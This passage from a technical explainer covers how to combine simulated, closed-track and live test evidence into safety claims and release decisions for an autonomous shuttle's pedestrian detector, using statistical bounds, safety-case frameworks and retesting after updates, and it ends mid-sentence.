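| Full-size car with lidar (Fremont and colleagues) | 1 unsafe run in 15 after a simulated pass | 3 safe runs in 8 after a simulated failure | Tests that failed in simulation were unsafe more often on the track |
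| Small car, corrupted images (Stocco and colleagues) | 25 of 86 simulated passes | About 18 of 199 simulated failures | Same order for the three networks, different order for the corruptions |
| Small car, adversarial images (Stocco and colleagues) | None of 4 simulated passes | 10 of 32 simulated failures | Chauffeur did best in both settings |
| Small car, hard route (Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2025) | Depth sensor: 4 of 8 real runs failed, none in simulation | Camera: all 5 simulated runs failed, none in reality | Reversed |
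| Small car, new room (Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2025) | Camera: all 3 real runs failed, none in simulation | None | Tied in simulation; depth sensor better in reality |

A simulator can rank systems correctly and still give the wrong failure rates. With corrupted images, DAVE-2 left the track without recovering on 43% of simulated laps, Chauffeur on 48% and Epoch on 68%. On the real track, the figures were 60%, 69% and 72%. The order is the same, so someone choosing the best of the three would have picked DAVE-2 either way. But if the limit were 50%, DAVE-2 and Chauffeur would have passed in the simulator and failed on the real track.

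A simulator can rank systems correctly but underestimate their error rates when it leaves out something that makes driving harder for all of them. For example, two versions of the shuttle's detector might miss 0.2% and 0.4% of pedestrians in a simulator without glare, but 2% and 4% on the road. The simulator results would show which version is better but underestimate both miss rates by a factor of ten.

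A simulator can rank systems in the wrong order if an effect it leaves out harms one system more than another. On the hard route, the simulated images caused errors in the camera network, while the simulated depth data was cleaner than the real data and made the other system look better than it was. Stocco and colleagues' three networks ranked in the same order in simulation and on real hardware, but this is limited evidence, since three systems would match by chance one time in six. As with open-loop scores, a simulated ranking is easier to trust between versions of one design than between different designs.

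## Combining simulated and live results in one estimate

The shuttle's team can run thousands of simulated crossings but only a few hundred live ones, and it can't simply pool the results. The zero-failure bound would put the miss rate below 1 in 6,800 after 20,000 simulated and 600 live encounters without a miss, but nearly all of that evidence comes from a simulated camera. A sound method has to allow for failures that occur only in reality.

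### Real failures after simulated passes

Suppose the team draws encounters at random from the operational profile and runs the same frozen system on each one twice, live and in simulation. When the live run fails, the simulated run either fails too or passes. Failures in both settings can't be more common than simulated failures as a whole, so

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(real failure and simulated pass)

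More simulation makes the estimate of P(simulated failure) more precise. It does not measure how often the shuttle fails in reality in cases that passed in simulation, because that requires running the real shuttle.

In an illustrative case, the team runs 20,000 simulated encounters without a miss. It also runs 200 live encounters, each paired with a simulated copy, and the live shuttle never misses someone it detected in the simulated copy. The 95% upper bounds are 0.015% for simulated misses and 1.5% for live misses that the simulator fails to reproduce. The bounds must be slightly wider for both to hold at once, which brings their total to about 1.53%. A million more simulations would only reduce the total to about 1.5%. To show that the shuttle meets its target of 1 miss in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 such pairs, which is as many live encounters as it would need without a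 simulator.

If the shuttle missed no pedestrians in the 200 live encounters, the simulations do not improve on the 1.5% bound from the live results alone. The inequality can help when real misses have occurred and the simulator reproduced them. Suppose that, at dusk in the rain, the shuttle misses six of 200 pedestrians, the simulator reproduces all six misses, and 600 of 20,000 further simulated encounters are misses. The live results alone give an upper bound of 5.8%, and the inequality lowers it to about 4.9%.

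Adding the simulated failure rate to the rate of failures seen only in live trials overstates the real failure rate by exactly the rate of false alarms, which are failures that occur only in simulation. In Stocco and colleagues' 285 pairs of laps with corrupted images, about 70% failed in simulation and another 9% failed only on the real track. The sum is 79%, but the real car failed on 72%.

The pairs must also follow the operational profile, however well the 20,000 simulations do.

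### Control variates

The inequality assumes nothing about how closely the simulator follows reality. If real and simulated results tend to rise and fall together, the team can use this to make a live average more precise. Statisticians call the method *control variates*. The shuttle's team could apply it to the distance at which stable tracking begins, again with illustrative figures:

1. The live distances in the 200 pairs average 18.2 m.
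2. The simulated distances for the same 200 encounters average 19.5 m.
3. The simulated distances for 20,000 further encounters average 19.25 m.
4. According to the simulator, the 200 encounters were therefore 0.25 m easier than usual.
5. The team multiplies this difference by a coefficient β, here 0.8, and subtracts it from the live average: 18.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 18.0 m.

The simulated distances are 1.3 m too long on average, but this does not bias the combined estimate because the correction uses only the difference between two simulated averages.

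Let F be the real result of an encounter and G the simulated one, with n pairs and N further simulations. The variance of the estimate is

Var(F − βG)/n + β²Var(G)/N

If β is too small, the estimate wastes information from the simulator. If it is too large, the estimate picks up the simulator's own random variation. The variance is lowest when β = N/(N + n) × Cov(F, G)/Var(G), which gives

lowest variance = (Var(F)/n) × (1 − ρ²N/(N + n))

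Here ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results, and Var(F)/n is the variance of the live average alone. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves this formula for robot testing. The table shows how many live-only encounters would give the same precision as the shuttle's 200 pairs.

| Correlation | 1,000 further simulations | 20,000 further simulations | Unlimited simulations |
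|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 216 | 220 | 220 |
| 0.8 | 429 | 546 | 556 |
| 0.95 | 807 | 1,879 | 2,051 |

When simulated and live results have a correlation of 0.8, going from 20,000 simulations to an unlimited number improves the estimate only as much as ten more live encounters would. A team with a weak simulator gains more from improving it than from running it longer.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on real cars and a neural reconstruction simulator. For the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, 138 paired drives and 781 further simulations gave the same precision as 807 real drives. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995, but the simulator had rebuilt each scene from the recorded drive. The recording supplied the positions of the traffic, which largely determine that distance. It is harder to reproduce whether the detector finds someone in a dark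 coat, so the correlation for the shuttle's missed detections will probably be lower.

In Luo and colleagues' experiment with a four-legged robot, the correlation between real and simulated speed errors was only 0.07. Using 200 pairs of real and simulated tests and 400 further simulations lowered the variance of the estimate by 0.3%. The researchers then used 50 of the pairs to train a network to predict the real result from the simulated one and the commanded speed, which raised the correlation to 0.62 and lowered the variance by about 6%. They say that matching this improvement without simulation would take 38% more real tests, but that figure seems to exclude the training pairs. The variance of a plain average is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so a 6% reduction is equivalent to about a dozen extra real tests.

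### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the simulated average by adding the *rectifier*, which is the average difference between the real and simulated results in the pairs. For the shuttle, the rectifier is 18.2 − 19.5 = −1.3 m, so the estimate is 19.25 − 1.3 = 17.95 m.

In this basic form, the method gives the same estimate as control variates with β fixed at 1, which can be less precise than the live average alone. If real and simulated distances vary equally, the 200 pairs give the same precision as 488 live encounters at a correlation of 0.8, but only 142 at a correlation of 0.3, where the team would do better to ignore the simulator. Later versions estimate β from the data, which adds uncertainty. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed results, these versions beat the live average only above a minimum correlation or sample size,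 and always do worse at zero correlation.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used the method to test a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp, and compared the method's confidence intervals with those from real tests alone.

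| Control model | Pairs | Further simulations | Correlation | Real tests saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for one task | 60 | 700 | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General model, four starting positions | 60 | About 2,100 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General model, three starting positions | 60 | Increased in steps | −0.05 | None |

For the one-task model, each pair consisted of an object's real score, averaged over five attempts, and its simulated score, averaged over 100. Averaging reduces random variation, which helps the two scores agree. The interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. For the general model, leaving out the hardest starting position removed most of the variation that the simulator could predict, so more simulation did not reduce the number of real tests needed.

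The mathematical guarantee requires the objects in the real tests and the additional simulations to come from the same distribution. The real tests used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while the additional simulations used digital objects from a separate library. Badithela and colleagues filtered out objects with no real counterpart, but the two sets may still differ in difficulty. The shuttle's team would have the same problem if its simulated pedestrians wore brighter clothes than real students.

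They also compared methods by using one simulator as "reality" for another, so they could calculate the true average from a separate large sample. In this test, intervals from control variates could contain the true average less often as the number of simulations grew. The variance formula may therefore overstate the precision of the estimate when a team estimates the variances from a few pairs. Badithela and colleagues instead use intervals that are valid for any sample size.

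Pairing isn't always possible. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) couldn't copy the real scenes from their block-stacking experiment into a simulator because they didn't know the blocks' exact positions. They trained a network on 5,000 simulated runs, and then on 100 real ones, to predict success from the first image. They used another 200 real images, taken without running the robot, as the further cases. The estimates had less variance than the average of the 100 real runs.

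The same approach can also use test results from earlier software versions. One driving experiment had 200 results for the current model, 1,000 for each of five earlier models and 257 scenes without results. Combining these reduced the variance by 38.4% compared with using the 200 results alone, equivalent to having about 325 results for the current model. The experiment used closed-loop simulation in place of real driving, so this reduction still needs to be confirmed on a road. The shuttle's team could use results from before the last retraining to train such a predictor. The scenes in the final estimate must still come from the operational profile.

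In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) object that existing methods don't gain in proportion to the abundant simulation available. Their own method uses simulations to predict whether the next real result will be above or below the running average, and gives the real result more weight when the prediction is stronger. The weighted average is more accurate than a plain one only if the reduction in variance outweighs the bias from the weighting. The method still needs real tests, so it doesn't remove the limit set by the inequality.

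### When the live trial has no misses

These methods rely on variation in the results, and the pass/fail results of a trial without misses have none. If a miss counts as 1 and a detection as 0, all 200 live results are 0 and their correlation with the simulated results is undefined. If the simulated copies also contain no misses, the rectifier is zero. If the 20,000 simulations contain no misses either, the usual formula gives a miss rate of 0% with a margin of error of zero, although the true rate could easily be 1%.

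A continuous measure such as tracking distance avoids this problem, because the shuttle records a distance even in trials it passes. Suppose the live distances have a standard deviation of 2 m and a correlation of 0.8 with the simulated ones. The live trials alone give an average of 18.2 m, with a 95% margin of error of 0.28 m. Combining them with the simulated results gives an estimate of 18.0 m and reduces the margin of error to 0.17 m.

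This is still an average. To convert it into a miss rate, the team has to assume a shape for the distribution of distances, including the rare short ones it hasn't seen. The 12 m limit is three standard deviations below the average, so the miss rate is about 1 in 740 if distances follow a normal distribution. It is about 1 in 170 if they follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same average and standard deviation, which produces more extreme values.

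The trial can't show which distribution is right, because 200 encounters would contain no miss 76% of the time under the normal distribution and 31% of the time under the other. A more precise average wouldn't help much either, because moving the average by its full margin of error changes the normal distribution's estimate only to between 1 in 560 and 1 in 980.

The team also has to assume that misses are extreme cases of the same process that causes ordinary late detections. Suppose the detector fails to find one pedestrian in 200, always someone in a dark coat against a hedge, until they are 8 m away. There is a 37% chance that the trial includes no such person, and the other detection distances would not reveal the problem. *Sim2Val* lists rare, severe outcomes as future work. The margin is therefore most useful for comparing software versions and spotting conditions in which the average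 comes close to 12 m.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Besides the evidence from pairs and simulations, the development team knows how it designed the shuttle and what it verified. A Bayesian analysis can include this knowledge in the prior, but a complete prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors can justify that much detail. When tests produce few or no failures, the unjustified details can determine the estimate.

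*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a partial prior. Before live testing, the assessor chooses a demanding failure rate, ε, and states their confidence, θ, that the system already achieves it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of 80% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Many complete priors fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that leaves the assessor least confident in the final claim.

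Suppose the final claim is that the failure rate is at most p, where p is larger than ε, and that n independent tests produce no failure. The worst prior then puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. Bayes' rule gives

confidence in the claim = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Each test without a failure multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by (1 − ε)/(1 − p). If p is 1 in 10,000 and ε is 1 in 100,000, this factor is only 1.00009, so confidence grows very slowly.

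*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's fatality benchmark. The prior claim was that the vehicles were already 100 times safer than human drivers. The table shows how far the vehicles must drive without a death to give 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

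| Method | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| Zero-failure bound, no prior | 275 million |
| 90% prior confidence in the stricter rate | 69 million |
| 10% prior confidence in the stricter rate | 476 million |

A strong prior cuts the required driving by three-quarters, while a weak one requires more driving than the ordinary bound. No amount of driving without a death can justify claiming a rate below the one in the prior. A single death also greatly increases the driving required. With 90% prior confidence, claiming at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death takes 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a conventional prior that treats all rates as equally likely.

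The obvious objection is that the conclusion depends largely on the prior. In the 69-million-mile example, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. The driving then raises confidence in a much weaker claim from at least 90% to 95%. Littlewood and Strigini had raised the same problem in 1993, and Strigini also co-wrote the 2019 study.

The study replies that the method makes the necessary belief explicit and adds no optimistic details to it. It also suggests that a strong belief could come, for example, from a simple safety system that can stop the vehicle without using machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. This answers the complaint about hidden assumptions, but someone still has to justify the number assigned to the belief. The study calls that an unsolved problem for the safety levels expected of road vehicles,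 and in 2025 Zhao and colleagues still described the choice of suitable priors as an open question.

For learned perception, the prior can't rest on a claim that the software is perfect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) contrasts simple protection software, which may be free of faults, with vehicle software that relies on imperfect machine learning.

The test record also needs to distinguish between types of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that lists only "four failures" doesn't show which were dangerous. They find that even cautious use of such incomplete records can produce dangerously optimistic claims. The shuttle's log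 should therefore record missed pedestrians separately from false detections. After the shuttle brakes, staff also have to work out what would have happened if it hadn't, because a safe stop doesn't prove that braking was necessary.

### The combined estimate for the shuttle

Suppose the shuttle completes its 600 live encounters without a miss, and development evidence supports some confidence that the miss rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The table shows the combined result from the formula above, assuming the encounters are independent. All figures are illustrative.

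| Prior confidence in at most 1 miss in 1,000 | Upper bound on the miss rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95% |
| 50% | 0.59% |
| 63% | 0.50% |
| 80% | 0.36% |
| 90% | 0.22% |

The live trial alone gives a bound of 0.5%, so the prior helps only if the team can justify more than 63% confidence in it. At 90% confidence, the bound falls below 0.25%.

The 20,000 simulated passes alone can't justify that 90%, because the inequality applies to the prior too. The team would also need 90% confidence that the simulator fails to reproduce a live miss in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, which takes about 2,300 pairs without such a disagreement. If those pairs also contained no live misses, they would bound the miss rate at 0.13% directly, and the team wouldn't need the prior.

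The additional support has to come from something other than more simulation, such as a record of similar detectors in service. A verified emergency brake could support a strong prior about the shuttle failing to stop, but not about the camera missing people. To use that prior, the team would have to change the claim to one about failures to stop and count those in the trial. The team also can't update the prior with any of the 600 encounters that helped to justify it.

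For the target of 1 miss in 10,000, the prior has to be even stricter. With 90% confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 100,000, the team would need about 8,300 live encounters without a miss instead of almost 30,000. The 600 it has would raise its confidence in meeting the target only from 90% to 90.5%, so almost all of that confidence would come from the prior.

The team should therefore report 0.5% as the result of the live trial and 0.22% as the result with a 90% prior, together with the evidence for that prior. An assessor who doesn't accept the evidence can still use the 0.5% figure.

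## What the evidence supports: safety cases, approval and retesting

The shuttle's team now has results from recordings, a simulator, a closed track and 20 hours of live driving. The team can work out what these results support by writing a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The argument starts with a claim about the whole vehicle and divides it into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough for a test or an inspection to support.

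### Four claims and their evidence

| Claim | Tests that support it | Assumption that the team must still defend |
|---|---|---|
| The model meets its requirement on defined data | Recorded drives that the developers kept out of training, scored by encounter and condition | The recordings cover the ODD, and the labels are right |
| The deployed system behaves the same way | The same recordings on the shuttle's own computer; delay measurements; shadow mode | The camera, computer, software and load match those in daily service |
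| The system handles the listed hazards | Closed-loop simulation; a dummy on a closed track | The list contains the hazards that matter, and the simulator reproduces what triggers them |
| The risk in service is below the target | Live encounters in the proportions of the operational profile, alone or in a combined estimate | The profile and the system stay the same, and the ground truth reveals the misses |

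Each claim needs its own evidence. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with people who test automated vehicles at nine companies. One engineer explained that a model can behave differently after it is converted from a development framework such as PyTorch to run on the vehicle's smaller computer. A model could therefore meet its requirement on a workstation but miss people on the road after conversion, even without retraining.

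The step from a detection score to a risk in service also needs an argument. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, found that existing safety cases mostly left it out. One template contained the claim that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and, further down, the claim that a network correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images that contain them. It did not show how the 87% affects the crash rate. Salay and colleagues propose a template that calculates the crash rate for each dangerous situation:

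crash rate = rate of the situation × share with dangerous perception errors × share of those that end in a crash

For the shuttle, the situation is an encounter and the dangerous error is a miss. Assuming, as before, 1 collision per 100 misses, the target allows about one collision every 13 years. Even with no misses, a live trial of this length only gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the miss rate, which allows up to 3.75 collisions a year, or about one every three months.

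The template further breaks down the share of dangerous errors by conditions that affect perception but not the vehicle's motion, which for the shuttle might include low sun. The result holds only if the team has identified every dangerous pattern of errors and all other parts of the vehicle work as designed. A worn brake pad could therefore raise the crash rate without contradicting the argument about perception.

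### The verification argument in AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, explains how to build the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. It divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Targets for acceptable risk have to come from the safety work on the whole vehicle. If those targets are wrong, a team can complete all six stages correctly and still be working towards the wrong miss rate.

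The verification stage takes the safety requirements one at a time. One of the shuttle's requirements is that the tracker follows a pedestrian by 12 m. If the team relies on testing, it has to show that:

- the verification was sufficiently independent of the development, and the developers did not see the test data;
- the test results meet the requirement;
- the test data are sufficient to check what the requirement is meant to achieve in the operating context;
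- the test platform and environment are sufficiently representative of the platform on which the model will run.

Mathematical proof can support or replace testing for some requirements. But such proofs don't yet scale to the networks in many industrial applications, according to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the method.

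For a team that has done most of its testing in the development environment, the hardest of these claims to support is that the test platform is representative. The 2021 guidance also gives the least help with this claim, as Hawkins and colleagues require evidence for it but do not develop it further. The shuttle's team could start by running its 2,000 recorded encounters on both the workstation and the shuttle's computer. Suppose the results differ in 14 encounters because the shuttle's computer rounds numbers more coarsely, and in three of those only the shuttle's computer misses the pedestrian. With these illustrative figures, changing the computer would by itself add 1.5 misses per 1,000 encounters, 15 times the target for the whole system. Comparing average scores would hardly show the difference.

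That check covers the computer but not the camera, the wiring or the weather. In the 2025 version, Paterson and colleagues expand the deployment stage to cover more of these. The developer first records the assumptions about hardware, sensors, software libraries and likely inputs, then checks the real platform against them and tests the integrated system. If the vehicle uses a newer version of a library, for instance, the developer has to show that it is compatible with the old one. Monitoring in service then checks for violations of the assumptions and can also reveal gaps in the hazard analysis. For example, when hospitals used a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, it correctly classified tissue as cancerous but marked too little of it on the map. This new hazard prompted a review of the hazard analysis.

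Paterson and colleagues advise testers to gather data with an adversarial mindset and to include more of the difficult but realistic cases than occur in ordinary use. This is sensible for checking a requirement, but the resulting failure rate needs to be weighted like that of any other scenario test.

Their example of a stop-sign detector also shows how a careful argument can leave a gap. They increase artificial fog in steps until the detector stops meeting its requirement, at a fog level of 0.5 in an illustrative graph. If fog in normal operation stays below that level, the developer may argue that the detector is robust enough. But this argument requires showing what real fog corresponds to 0.5, and artificial fog was a poor guide to real fog in the comparison of image corruptions described earlier.

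Similar care is needed when the rest of the system compensates for the network's errors. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that is right in 80% of images, combined with software that takes a majority vote over consecutive images. A vote over five images would be right 94% of the time if the errors were independent, but only 80% of the time if whatever caused an error in one image, such as a dark coat, caused it in all five. A safety case that relies on voting therefore needs results from whole encounters.

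### SMIRK: a safety case built in a simulator

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in the simulator ESI Pro-SiVIC. A simulated radar reports any object that the car would reach in under four seconds. A YOLOv5 network checks the camera image for a pedestrian there, and a second network, part of the *safety cage*, rejects detections that don't resemble the training data. If a pedestrian detection remains, the car brakes as hard as it can.

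Borg and colleagues deliberately chose a very small ODD: rural roads in clear daylight, speeds up to 70 km/h, clean sensors, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. They identified two hazards, which were missing a pedestrian and braking for something that isn't one ("ghost braking"). They derived numerical requirements from these hazards and checked whether the system met them on 208,884 simulated images not used in training.

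| Measure | Limit | Network alone | Network with safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

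The network needs the safety cage to meet the limit on false detections. But the cage also rejects real pedestrians, raising the number missed within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. Men account for 92% of the additional misses. With the cage, the component misses 3.8% of the men and 0.1% of the women. Both rates are below 7%, so the component can meet the requirement despite this difference. It can also meet the requirement while missing partly hidden pedestrians in 226 of 1,031 images (22%).

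Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements, but the last row of the table gives reason to doubt this. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, while the test used a limit of 3%. With its safety cage, the component had two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, so it passes the test but fails the requirement as written. An assessor can spot this discrepancy only because the group published the requirements alongside the results.

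The evidence is weaker than the number of images suggests. The simulator offers few kinds of pedestrian, and the system tests used six pedestrian appearances, so another 200,000 images of the same figures would add little. Borg and colleagues note that hardly anything else varies between scenes except the clouds.

The group then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen from 2,430 combinations of distance, speed, angle and appearance so that every pair of values occurred at least once. The car braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one collision, the car was travelling at 11 m/s, braked for a pedestrian 15 m away and hit them at 3.1 m/s. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 m/s before hitting them. Both count as passes, because the safety requirement is to start braking when a collision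 is imminent.

In the second collision, the car and pedestrian had about a second before impact, long enough for hard braking to cut the car's speed by several metres per second. The recorded delay was zero, but it covers only the time between the radar's report and the brake command. It excludes any delay in the radar reporting the pedestrian or in the brakes taking effect. The test is therefore stronger evidence of how quickly the recognition component responded than of how quickly the whole car did.

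In 13 further scenarios, the system never braked for a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid. It also passed all the scenarios when the group randomly changed their numerical values by up to 10%.

SMIRK can easily support the AMLAS claim that its test platform is representative, because it is both tested and used in the simulator. Borg and colleagues state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They expect its requirements to carry over to real systems, but say the work on data and deployment would change most. The table shows what a developer would still need.

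| Subject | Evidence in the SMIRK case | Still needed for a real car |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that aren't pedestrians | Simple shapes such as cones and cubes | Bushes, signs, animals, shadows and whatever else real roads contain |
| Radar | The same signature for every pedestrian and a spherical one for every other object | Measurements of real people and objects |
| Camera | Rendered images with clean sensors and an overhead sun | Images from the car's own camera, with its blur, glare and dirt |
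| Timing | At most 51.6 ms for the network on the test computer | The whole delay on the car's hardware, from exposure to braking |
| Ground truth | Exact positions from the simulator | An independent record of who was there |

### How testers decide that the evidence suffices

Even with a good safety case, someone still has to decide when to stop testing. Borg and colleagues also followed a draft of ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that can arise in road vehicles without any malfunction, such as when a working camera can't distinguish a dark coat from a hedge. They found that the draft left each organization to decide how to collect evidence and how to argue that it is sufficient.

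The process in that draft does suggest how to divide the work between the tests. Developers first verify that the system handles the known dangerous scenarios. They then look for unknown ones and estimate how likely the vehicle is to meet them. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the system and start again. For the shuttle, simulation and the closed track suit the known scenarios, because staff can repeat them at will. Live driving is better at revealing the unknown ones. If 600 encounters reveal no new kind of hazard, the team can say with 95% confidence that such hazards occur in fewer than 0.5% of encounters, provided the staff would have recognized one.

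Under the EU and UN approval rules described earlier, too, a manufacturer can't treat a list of passed scenarios as the whole argument.

The 2026 interviews give some idea of how companies make the decision in practice. Song and colleagues spoke to one person at each of the nine companies, which were in six countries, for 45 to 75 minutes. Interviewees described several ways of judging whether they had tested enough:

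- comparing results with requirements that the team had set before the tests;
- measuring performance and how many kinds of scenario the tests had covered;
- releasing the system in stages, with a mileage target for each;
- checking that the vehicle's behaviour stays consistent as the mileage grows;
- relying on experience where the boundary is unclear.

Time and money also influenced how much testing companies did. One interviewee treated certification scenarios as a minimum and statistics on human drivers as a higher standard. Another used structured safety arguments but still found it hard to define "safe enough". Nobody reported a generally effective way to set the final acceptance criterion or to reproduce occasional failures.

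Mileage targets are easy to apply, but they support a claim about risk only if they are derived from a failure rate and a confidence level. Consistent behaviour over a short distance is even weaker evidence, as the calculation for the shuttle's 600 encounters showed.

Nine interviews can show which practices exist, but not how common they are. Even if the nine companies had been a random sample, a practice none of them used could still exist at up to 28% of companies, by the same zero-failure calculation as for the shuttle. The sample was not random, because the researchers found seven of the nine people through existing contacts. They also relied on the interviewees' accounts and did not inspect any test reports. Later interviews produced few new themes, which suggests that the list of practices is reasonably complete for companies like these. The lack of a good acceptance criterion fits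 the rest of the evidence, but nine interviews can't establish that no company has one.

Song and colleagues used the interviews to develop a six-stage framework in which a team can release the system, restrict its ODD, test more or redesign it. They have not yet tried the framework on an industrial project, so for now it is mainly useful as a checklist.

### Retesting after an update

The team's decision applies to only one version of the system. In the TIGARS project, Bloomfield and colleagues measured the effect of retraining on a network used in computer security to classify communication sessions as clean or as attacks. They trained it on 40% of a public dataset, retrained it with another 40% added, and tested both versions on the remaining 170,603 sessions.

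Accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but the new version misclassified 784 sessions that the old one had classified correctly. Bloomfield and colleagues call these errors *regression faults*. If the rounded accuracies were exact, the old version made about 3,900 errors and the new one about 1,700. Retraining would have corrected about 3,000 errors and introduced 784, so almost half of the remaining errors would be new. The proportions for a pedestrian detector may be quite different.

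New errors can do disproportionate harm if another part of the system relied on the old behaviour. Suppose the shuttle's lidar often misses people in front of a hedge, but the camera detector finds them. If retraining makes the detector miss them too, both sensors fail together. Bloomfield and colleagues did not test this case, but they see no evidence to rule it out. They did find regression faults in groups of networks that vote on the answer, so combining networks doesn't eliminate these faults.

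AMLAS requires developers to repeat the deployment stage each time they update the component. The shuttle's team can still keep at least some of what it has collected.

| Evidence | What the team can reuse after retraining | What it has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled recordings | Video and labels, unless the new training used them | The detector's run, compared encounter by encounter |
| Shadow-mode video | Video and ground truth | A replay on the shuttle's computer at the original frame rate |
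| Video from supervised driving | Footage up to the moment when the new version would have acted differently | The drive itself, if the outcome matters |
| Simulated crossings | Scenarios and random seeds | Every run |
| Matched real and simulated scenes | Both sets of images | The comparison, because the new network may rely on different features |
| Closed-track tests | Measurements of the brakes | A selection of runs with the dummy |
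| Delay measurements | Time for exposure and transfer | Time in the network, and the total |

Shadow-mode video is the most valuable item in the table. The old detector had no control over the vehicle, so the camera would have recorded the same images with any other detector. The team can replay all 600 encounters to see what the new version would have reported, if the replay also reproduces the original timing and any dropped frames. In supervised driving, by contrast, the old version's braking affected the images.

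A replay counts as independent evidence only if the recordings didn't influence the new version. If a miss in the live trial led to the retraining, the team needs new encounters to support its claim. Replaying the same recordings with many versions can also mislead. Suppose the team tests 20 versions on the same 600 encounters, and each version has a true miss rate of 0.5%. Each has about a 5% chance of having no misses. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one version had no misses would be 64%. If the team released that version and reported its clean result, luck would make the version look better than it is. As when choosing thresholds, the team should use separate recordings to choose between versions.

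The number of recorded encounters also limits what the test can show. Even if the new version detects everyone the old one found in 2,000 encounters, it could still introduce new misses at a rate of 0.15%, which is 15 times the shuttle's target. To check an update against the target, the team needs an archive of about 30,000 encounters. At 62 MB a second, ten seconds of raw video for each would take up about 19 TB, compared with more than 220 TB for the full 1,000 hours. These figures are illustrative, but the saving is large enough to justify planning the archive before the first trial.

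Salay and colleagues' formula helps show which parts of the risk estimate an update affects. Retraining doesn't change how often people cross the road, so the team can keep that figure, but it needs new evidence for the miss rate. The share of misses that end in a collision may also change, for instance if the new version loses track of people for longer, so the team should compare how long the gaps in tracking last as well as how many there are.

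### The release decision for the shuttle

Suppose the shuttle has passed its simulated and closed-track tests and has completed 600 live encounters, in the same mix as in normal service, without a miss. The team wants to run it at 20 km/h without a safety driver. The figures below are illustrative.

| Option | What the live evidence supports | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed throughout the ODD | A miss rate below 0.5% | The target is 50 times stricter |
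| Restrict the ODD to dry daylight | A miss rate below 0.63%, from 474 encounters | The excluded conditions are gone, but the target is no closer |
| Restrict the speed to 10 km/h | A stopping distance of 4.1 m instead of 10.7 m | Nobody knows how many people the detector would find too late even for 4.1 m |
| Test more | Nothing new until the results arrive | Staff time, and a later release |

The team should not proceed. The system falls short of the target, and the estimate of 1 collision per 100 misses partly relied on a safety driver who would no longer be there.

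Excluding dusk in the rain from the ODD makes sense, because that condition accounts for only about 12 of the 600 encounters and has an upper bound of 22%. But excluding a condition doesn't add evidence about the others, which is why the bound for dry daylight is slightly worse than the overall one. A lower speed reduces the harm from late detections and gives a safety driver time to react, but it can't by itself justify removing the driver.

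The remaining option is more testing, which can be done while the shuttle is in ordinary passenger service, with a person driving and the detector running in shadow mode. Supporting the target in dry daylight requires 29,956 encounters in those conditions without a miss. Dry daylight makes up 79% of service, so this would take about 37,900 encounters in all, or 1,260 hours. Recording about half of the shuttle's yearly service, spread over all seasons, would be enough. Labelling the results at the rate assumed earlier would take about 4,600 staff hours, or two to three people's work for a year.

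In the meantime, the team can begin supervised driving at 10 km/h in dry daylight to test how the planner and brakes respond to real people. It shouldn't add these encounters to the count for 20 km/h, because the detector's task is easier at the lower speed.

Before the year starts, the team should write down what each result will mean:

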